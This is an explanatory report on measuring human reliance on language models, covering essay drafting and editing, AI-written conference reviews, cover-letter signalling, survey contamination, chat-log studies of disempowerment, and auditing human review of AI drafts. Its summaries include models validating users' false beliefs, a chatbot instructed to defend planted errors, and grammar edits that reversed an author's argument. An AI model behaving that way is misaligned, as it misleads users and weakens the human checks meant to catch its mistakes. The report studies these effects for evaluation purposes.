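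GPT-4o labelled the essays by stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone (p about 0.02). If 30 per cent of the essays written alone had been neutral, for example, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew on their own experience. On a map of the embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's, while lighter users' essays were spread out among those written alone.

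Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, as you would expect when a model writes much of the text. They were about as satisfied with the result as the control group and found the writing about as much of a struggle. The satisfaction result is more useful to an evaluator, because it means a staff survey asking whether people are happy with their AI-assisted letters will probably miss how much of their own work the model has displaced.

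The neutral essays are harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but their questionnaires didn't record what anyone thought about money and happiness before writing. They randomised access to the model, but people decided how heavily to use it, and someone with no firm view may be more likely to let a model write the essay. Using the model may also have made some people realise that the question was harder than they had thought.

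Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid self-selection. If the lighter users were neutral as often as the control group, the relative increase across the 55 would be about 34 per cent. In groups this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How the balance of opinion can shift

Suppose the benefits office asks 100 claimants for written comments on a plan to replace its phone line with an online form. Forty are in favour, 30 are against and 30 have no clear view. Thirty-three of them, with the same mix of opinions, let a model draft their replies. If drafting raises the neutral share by as much as the difference found in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, about 17 of these 33 replies will be neutral instead of 10.

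| | In favour | Against | No clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' opinions | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Replies, if the model softens both sides equally | 36 | 27 | 37 |
| Replies, if it softens only those in favour | 33 | 30 | 37 |

Nobody has changed their mind, but the most common reply now expresses no clear view. In the last row, the plan's lead has shrunk from ten to three. This could happen if the people who used the model were mostly on one side, or if the model's drafts were more cautious about one side of the question.

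The example assumes that heavy use causes the neutrality, which the study doesn't establish. The office could test this by asking each claimant to tick a box for or against before writing, and comparing the ticks with the stance of the letters. If they differ mainly in letters that a model drafted, the office should trust the ticks.

### Edits to finished essays

Many people write their own text and ask a model only to correct it. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this kind of use with 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then written a second draft. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They asked for five kinds of revision, from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument.

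The students' revisions were small and moved the embeddings in many different directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly moved the embeddings in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared word frequencies before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. Students' revisions scored between about 0.2 and 0.3. In a general revision, Claude Haiku, the model that distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. The models cut pronouns by roughly 40 to 60 per cent and used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

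Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped the "perhaps".

The paper's abstract says that even grammar-only edits significantly alter meaning, but the measurements support this less well than the example does. On one embedding model, grammar corrections by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by 0.04 to 0.05, while their "minimal" edits shifted them by 0.24 to 0.35. The instruction for minimal edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the large changes aren't surprising. On a different embedding model, adding the expert's comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift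 for Gemini and GPT-5 mini. Some of those comments were about claims and evidence, so the models may simply have been following them.

Someone who asks only for corrected grammar will therefore probably get back something close to what they wrote, with some risk that a sentence's meaning is reversed. The size of that risk is unknown because Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of changed conclusions but don't count them.

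### Whether polishing preserves content

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, they report that models keep the content of a text while making its style more like everyone else's. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, contains three studies and draws on more than 880,000 texts.

In one experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. Across all the texts they had models rewrite, 87 per cent of the similarity scores between original and rewritten versions were above 0.95. In an earlier version of the paper, four people compared 20 rewritten stories with the originals and rated nearly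 all very similar. But the variance of writing complexity, a score that combines variety of vocabulary with sentence structure, fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the dataset and the model.

The same team looked for convergence in real writing from 2018 to 2024. Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news, but the evidence that AI caused the decline is uneven. The abstracts had already been getting more alike before ChatGPT, and in local news the share of AI-written articles didn't reliably predict later falls in variance. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024 and found more of the words LLMs favour, but no decline in vocabulary variety. Articles with varied vocabularies can still resemble one another, so this result doesn't rule out convergence between writers.

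Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess traits such as age, gender, political party and personality from people's own writing, then ran them on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points, according to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some clues faded, such as the link between pronouns and extraversion, but others survived, including the link between negative words and neuroticism.

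Part of that fall may come from the classifiers. They were trained on unpolished text, so they could fail on an unfamiliar style even if the clues are still there. An evaluator can check this by training a second classifier on rewritten texts. If it does as well as the original did on unpolished text, the rewritten texts still contain the information, and readers may learn to find it again.

Losing such clues isn't always harmful. A claimant may be glad that the office can no longer guess his schooling from his spelling. But a psychologist who screens patients' writing for signs of depression would lose clues that both she and the patient need.

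The two papers agree on style but measured different things about content. Sourati and colleagues asked whether a polished text stays close to the original, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked how far the model moved the text compared with how far its author would have moved it, and in which direction. A text can have a similarity of 0.95 to the original and still have changed several times as much as its author would have changed it. Many of Sourati and colleagues' texts, such as the stories, also took no position that could be reversed, whereas changing half a dozen words can reverse the position of an argumentative essay. And Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users weren't polishing a text of their own.

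Neither paper counts how often a light edit changes a claim. Measuring this would require people to compare originals with edited versions sentence by sentence and record every altered claim. They would need to do the same for a human copy-editor's edits, because copy-editors also change meanings occasionally.

### Conference reviews

People paid a few dollars to write an essay may not care much what it argues. Reviewers at a scientific conference have more reason to care what they write, because their colleagues can see it. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can study them.

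Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran his company's commercial AI detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half. To estimate its false positive rate, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, when people still wrote them unaided. It labelled about one in 10,000 of these as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated.

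Error rates matter because there are so many human reviews. About 59,000 of the 2026 reviews were not flagged as fully AI-generated. Across that many human reviews, a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag about six, and one that wrongly flags five in 100 would flag about 3,000. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested 18 open-source detectors on peer reviews, and most struggled to catch AI-written ones without also flagging more than a few human ones. Emi's check on old reviews also doesn't measure how many AI-written reviews the detector missed, so the true share may be higher than 21 per cent.

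NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, found that 273 of 969 position papers submitted in 2026 scored 100 per cent on the same company's detector. A paper gets that score when the detector finds AI-generated text in every stretch of it, so a person may still have written some of the words.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared fully human and fully AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 ICLR papers that had at least one of each. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference is 0.3 points, or 7 per cent, although it is given as a full point in the paper's abstract. Papers get about four reviews each, so one AI-generated review would raise a paper's average by less than 0.1.

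The reasons given in the reviews differed more than the scores. An LLM picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table gives the share of reviews that mentioned each strength or weakness, calculated from the proportions that Abdulhai and colleagues published.

| Point mentioned | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
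| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

Complaints about unclear writing were more than twice as common in human reviews as in AI-generated ones. A model can probably understand a badly written paper that would confuse a human reader, so an AI-generated review may leave out a problem that only a person could report. The paper also reports that AI-generated reviews were 136 per cent more likely to mention reproducibility, but this is an increase from 2 to 4 per cent.

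Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out differences in the papers but not in the reviewers. Reviewers who were short of time or outside their field may have been more likely to use AI, and perhaps would have been more lenient even without it. Abdulhai and colleagues write that ICLR prohibited AI-generated reviews, but ICLR describes a policy that allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it. Emi notes that having an LLM write the whole review could still breach the conference's ethics code.

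Even if AI reviews are good, it can still matter whether a person wrote them. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that a conference satisfied with model judgement should automate reviewing openly. If it wants human judgement, it can't just check the quality of each AI review, because that takes as much work as reviewing the paper. The benefits office faces the same choice with its unread letters.

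### Applications that no longer distinguish applicants

Employers read cover letters partly because the effort behind them is evidence about the applicant. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action is evidence of a quality only if it is easier for people who have that quality. Suppose a programmer who understands a job can write a tailored letter in 20 minutes, while one who doesn't would need two hours and usually won't bother. A tailored letter is then some evidence of the applicant's ability. If a model writes equally good letters for both in seconds, the employer can't use them to tell the two apart, even if every sentence is true.

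Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. For coding jobs, they used an LLM to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before LLMs spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26 (prices ranged from $30 to $250). Tailored proposals also reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully.

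After LLMs spread, employers paid much less for tailoring in workers' proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before LLMs and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 per cent less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Able workers lost out because they tended to charge more and employers could no longer see their greater ability. Other visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the site, hardly helped because they explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. These simulated results assume a complete loss of the signal, so they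 give an idea of what is at stake but don't measure what has happened.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website introduced its AI tool in April 2023. They had data on more than five million cover letters for over 100,000 jobs. Only workers on certain membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters over the same months. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

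Access to the tool increased the tailoring of workers' letters by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it increased tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had written generic letters gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from employers then fell by 52 per cent. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so the correlation also fell for letters written without it, and workers who still wrote their own lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. That may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

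Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires or in wages. The hiring result does little to contradict the simulation, which predicted only a 1.5 per cent fall in the hiring rate. The simulation's main prediction was that less able people would be hired, and that can't be tested by counting hires. It also predicted a larger fall in wages, and the wage result does count against that prediction, at least in the first five months.

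Workers mostly submitted the tool's letters with little or no editing. Among letters from the same worker, each standard deviation of extra editing time came with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, which is about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Workers may have spent longer on the jobs they suited best, so the editing itself may not explain all of the increase.

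An employer, or an office that reads claimants' letters, can check whether features of the text still predict what they used to. If well-argued applications no longer predict good work, the employer should stop ranking applicants by them and use something that requires effort, such as a short paid trial.

### Survey answers and ratings

Researchers, companies and governments also collect human input as data. An answer that a model wrote is poor evidence of what the respondent thinks, even if it is sensible. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers used an LLM for a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) covers seven survey studies and reports significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after 2022.

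The rate of suspected AI use in online surveys now seems to depend heavily on which company supplies the respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, funded the study and built the detector.

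Researchers disagree about how seriously AI threatens online surveys. Westwood (2025) calls it a potential existential threat. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the case and mixes up separate risks. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it.

Most survey answers are short, which makes them especially hard for text detectors to classify. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) therefore recommends recording keystrokes. Someone who types 80 words produces hundreds of keystrokes with pauses and corrections, while someone who pastes them produces almost none. The method misses people who read a chatbot's answer and retype it. In the paper's experiments, asking people not to use AI had less effect than other measures, and blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the data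 on Mechanical Turk.

A detector's error rates determine how to interpret its flags. If it catches a share s of AI-written answers and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share of AI answers = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of a survey's answers and catches 90 per cent of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags one human answer in 1,000, about 1 per cent of the answers are AI-written. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it would have flagged just as many answers even if nobody had used AI.

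Even a modest share of AI answers can change a survey's conclusions, because models' answers tend to lean in the same direction. Suppose people are evenly split on a policy, but a model's answers favour it nine times out of ten. If 1 per cent of the answers are AI-written, the survey will show 50.4 per cent support. If 16 per cent are, it will show 56.4 per cent, which looks like a clear majority.

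*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares survey results before and after removing suspicious answers. This is a sensible check, but it can't show the effect of answers that nobody suspected, and it may exclude honest people who write like a chatbot. The paper found that automated detectors had limits and that people still needed to inspect the answers.

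Ratings are harder to check than written text, since a score of 4 out of 5 has no writing style that might show whether a model produced it. Suppose two people rating the same texts agree 70 per cent of the time. Half of all raters then start copying their scores from one model, which agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. A quarter of pairs now consist of two copiers, who always agree, so overall agreement rises to 77.5 per cent. Researchers usually take higher agreement as a sign of better data. If they use these ratings to evaluate the same model, they will partly be comparing it with itself.

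## Reading reliance from records of real use

In an experiment, the researcher decides what people work on and when the model is wrong, whereas chat records show what people ask a model to do when nobody has set them a task. Companies that run chatbots hold millions of these records. The records also include details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels, so most of the companies' own research uses methods that let researchers avoid reading them.

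### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic's tool for this is called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant ever disagrees with the user, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers. It groups similar free-text answers, drops any group with too few users or conversations, and has Claude describe the rest. The researcher sees only the descriptions and totals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of three such studies and failed.

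Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the same secrecy makes such errors hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each one, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Three outside groups that used the tool in 2026 first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude's users, who have fewer casual and creative conversations.

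Researchers validate these labels against human ones, as they do when an LLM rates essays, but simple agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If one conversation in a hundred shows it, a classifier that always answers "no" agrees with a careful reader 99 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

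*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort personal questions by how much of the judgement the user hands over. A user who asks "Does this text mean that she is upset?" hands over the interpretation, while one who asks for a few ways to read the text doesn't. Two people independently labelled 219 examples to check the model. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a classifier that always answers "no". The two people's kappa with each other was 0.67, and each one's kappa with the model was above 0.65, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

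### Less questioning of finished work

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Anthropic started from a list of 24 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled AI use. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat, and Anthropic used a yes/no classifier to detect each of those.

In 12.3 per cent of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or a similar piece of finished work. Users in these conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

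These drops are hard to interpret without the rates they start from, which can be worked out from Anthropic's other figures. Users pointed out missing context four times as often in conversations where they refined the first response as in those where they didn't, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts that gap at 17.1 percentage points. The two rates must therefore be about 22.8 and 5.7 per cent. Since users refined the response in 85.7 per cent of conversations, the overall rate is about 20 per cent. The same method gives about 16 per cent for questioning the reasoning.

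| Behaviour | No finished work | Finished work | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out missing context | about 21% | about 16% | a quarter |
| Questions the reasoning | about 16% | about 13% | a fifth |

With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain either drop. People rarely do these things at all, which is more striking than the drops. About four in five conversations contain no remark about missing context, whatever the model produced.

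The drop may be somewhat larger than it looks. Users pointed out missing context 5.2 points less often when Claude produced finished work. But they also refined the response 9.7 points more often, and refining is associated with more questioning. If that association were equally strong in both kinds of conversation, we would expect users who got finished work to have pointed out missing context about 1.7 points more often.

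Anthropic offers three explanations. Polished work may look as if it needs no checking. The tasks may differ, since factual precision matters less in designing a web page than in analysing a contract. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Only the first would be harm from reliance, and the data can't distinguish between the three.

Anthropic found that the rates barely changed from day to day or between six languages. This shows that the sample was large enough, but the rates would be just as stable if the classifier misread a behaviour in the same way every day. Anthropic also advises users to keep refining, because refining is correlated with every other good behaviour. Part of that correlation comes from overlapping definitions. For example, a user who replies that the draft ignores the disability supplement is both pointing out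 missing context and refining the response.

### Delegating personal judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower the user. For example, a model might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, tell her that her partner is a narcissist, or write the message that ends the relationship.

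A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each of the three kinds of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study as conversations per million.

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
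|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 17,000 | 4,100 | 760 |
| Value judgements | 14,000 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Actions | 21,000 | 8,800 | 170 |

Each severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, the largest category, the rate was below 1 per cent.

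Distorted actions mostly involved complete scripts. In one group of conversations, the model wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came back for more. Some later told Claude that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", recognising that the model had displaced their own input. Few conversations showed signs that a user had acted on a distortion and regretted it (about 180 per million) or had acted on a false belief (about 480 per million). The true numbers could be higher, because the classifier could detect such cases only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation.

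Under this definition, deferring to the model or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against her own values. The caseworker who forgets how to calculate an award would barely show up in the results, so a low rate in this study is weak evidence that deskilling or unread letters are rare.

### What one in a thousand means

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The number of people affected could be very different. Suppose 50,000 people have 20 conversations each, and one conversation in a thousand is severe. Those 1,000 severe conversations could come from 1,000 people having one each, which is 2 per cent of users, or from 50 people whose conversations were all severe. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation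 in isolation, so they can't tell these two cases apart.

When the rate is this low, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they can with detectors of AI-written text. If 1,000 conversations in a million are severe, and a classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, more than half of its flags will be wrong.

The classifier for distorted beliefs flagged only 760 conversations per million as severe, so it can't raise false alarms more often than that. But we can't tell from this how many of the 760 are real. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, or 350 labels in all. The classifiers gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. Even finding no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations would rule out only false-alarm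 rates above about 6 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

Rating a conversation one level too high or too low is a small error for most purposes, but in the rarest category such errors can outnumber the correct ratings. About 50 times as many conversations were rated as having moderate potential for distorted actions as severe potential, so wrongly rating one moderate case in 50 as severe could account for the whole severe figure. The classifier may also have rated some severe cases too low, and the initial filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. The combined figure for moderate and severe cases is therefore more trustworthy than the severe figure alone.

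An evaluator could resolve most of this uncertainty by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission. If 150 of 200 sampled conversations were real cases, the estimate of 760 would fall to 570 before any correction for missed cases.

### Whether the rate is rising

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

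The people who leave ratings may have changed, however. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so all other conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 others are complaints about failures. If the complaints fall to 100, the total falls to 700, and the same 30 conversations rise from 3 per cent of it to 4.3 per cent, even though users rely on the model no more than before.

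Evidence that doesn't depend on ratings supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues analysed chat histories donated by 52 people, about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among questions on personal matters, the share that left the judgement to the model rose steadily (r = 0.80 over three-month periods). The donors already used chatbots for personal questions, and the category is broad enough to include asking the model to write a text saying that one can't make it to dinner.

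Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often gave the model, and donors tended to underestimate how often they asked it to decide for them. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said the amount was about right. An organisation that asks staff how they use a model should expect similar errors in their answers.

### When users approve

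Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. This matters because developers train models partly on human preferences. Usually, people compare responses, a preference model learns to predict which ones they will favour, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer responses that confirm their suspicions or write their messages for them, the assistant will learn to give more of those responses, even if no one intends it.

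Approval fell below the usual rate when users showed signs of having acted on the model's scripts or moral verdicts in ways that weren't their own. This drop is weaker evidence that users changed their minds than it seems, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs up. More worryingly, users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated the conversation favourably, so a developer could not tell from their ratings that anything was wrong.

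*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a small test of whether later ratings would be more useful. Eight people rated responses when they received them and again afterwards, which produced 71 pairs of ratings. Trust was the only one of several ratings to change reliably (p = 0.045), and when it changed, it usually fell. Because the sample was so small and the result was so close to the significance threshold, it justifies little more than a larger trial.

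Training on preferences may not have this effect in practice. Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and selected the responses that a standard preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering responses much, so the preference model neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized them. Preference data are also only one influence on a model, since developers also give models written principles, including some about not fostering dependence.

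High approval doesn't prove that a conversation was bad for the user. A claimant who can't write a formal complaint may have good reason to be delighted with a model's version. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their finding could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The approval rate doesn't show whether it reflects that wish or a preference people would later regret.

### Signs at the keyboard

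Chat logs contain only what people type to the model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and pauses. Their 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's answers for the article and 20 in its answers for the trip, and scored overreliance on those tasks as the share of these errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared people's results with and without the chatbot.

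The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, converted each into a list of numbers, and had a program group similar stretches. The program found 154 groups, and 54 passed tests of consistency. Eighteen of those 54 came from people with unusually high or low overreliance, and the researchers interpreted what those people were doing.

| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
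|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pastes long passages five or six times a minute, unedited | Pastes one to three times and often edits afterwards |
| Article and trip | No distinct sign | Reads through the task before anything else |
| Ranking | Returns to the chatbot's answer for each item | Reads the answer once, then ranks the items alone |
| Article | Scrolls quickly and pastes whole blocks | Places the cursor precisely and changes words |
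| Ranking | Pauses, questions the chatbot, then accepts its answer | No distinct sign |

The last sign raises a problem with counting questions as scrutiny. The AI Fluency Index would count a user who asks the model to explain its reasoning as evaluating the answer. In this experiment, nine people who did something similar showed high overreliance, and one of them said the chatbot "convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, and a current model might well have corrected itself, but a model's defence of its own answer still isn't an independent check.

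These signs don't yet predict who will leave an error uncorrected. A group passed the consistency tests only if its average overreliance scores in the training and held-out recordings were within 0.15 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used that comparison to choose the groups, so it can't also show how well the groups would work on new people. They also gave each stretch of a recording its user's score for the whole task, so a careful minute by a careless person counted as careless. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

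Pasting was bound to look bad in their design, because the chatbot's text always contained planted errors, which anyone who pasted it whole would copy. In the benefits office, 99 drafts in 100 are correct, so someone who pastes without editing has usually done nothing wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the signs to trigger gentle prompts, such as highlighting names and figures in pasted text. That makes more sense than using them to judge staff.

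### What happens outside the chat

Much of the checking that matters happens outside the chat log. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people differ widely in whether and how they check a chatbot's answers, with some using a web search and others a second AI tool. In Anthropic's records, a caseworker who compares every draft with the claimant's file would look the same as one who signs each draft without reading it. Both may be missing from the records studied, since the three outside studies excluded business accounts and *Who's in Charge?* covered only consumer use.

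One of those outside studies, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), drew on about 250,000 conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, the study found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted the output instead of using it verbatim. This helps put the scripted love letters in perspective, since they come from a small minority of conversations. But a transcript includes only the changes a user asks for or mentions, so researchers can't tell from it what she edited after copying the text out, or what she sent.

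The records also don't show how things turned out. A message that a user sent verbatim may have saved a friendship, and a document that nobody questioned may have been correct. An employer could fill some of these gaps by linking the logs to people's later edits, corrections, or complaints. Anthropic has linked usage to survey answers in its Economic Index, which shows what users think but not whether the work was right.

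Records of what people chose to do also can't establish cause. To test whether polish makes users check less, a company could take an answer with a deliberate omission, randomly show it to users as either plain text or a formatted document, and compare how many in each group notice the omission.

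## Checking whether a human review step works

An organisation whose staff approve a model's work can observe things that chat records leave out. It decides who reviews the work, what they see and how long they have, and it can include a wrong draft to see whether anyone stops it. The benefits office can therefore test whether the caseworker's signature protects claimants.

An auditor would first check whether the reviewer is able to disagree with a draft, which takes time, information, skill and authority. The auditor would then count how often the reviewer does disagree, and finally plant errors to see how many the reviewer catches. This order saves effort. If the reviewer has 20 seconds for each letter, the auditor can tell that most errors get missed without planting any.

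The procedure below suits a person "in the loop", who approves each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with being "on the loop", which means watching and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop", which means setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers tend to start rubber-stamping when volume is high. For a reviewer on the loop, the auditor would also have to test the system that flags exceptions, because the reviewer looks only at the cases it flags.

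### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), it requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret outputs, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard those outputs. The paper adds that such rules give little indication of whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. An office could install a reject button, run a training day on automation bias and still not know whether anyone catches errors.

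These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, gives the same timetable.

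High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. Organisations using high-risk systems must also ensure that the people overseeing them are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The postponement gives an office about a year to check whether its reviewers can do what Article 14 describes.

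### Time and information

Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer who handles 600 items in an eight-hour day without breaks has 48 seconds for each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 200 words in that time but has no time left to compare them with the file. The caseworker has forty letters and therefore 12 minutes for each. Recalculating an award takes about ten minutes, so a full check is just possible if there are no interruptions.

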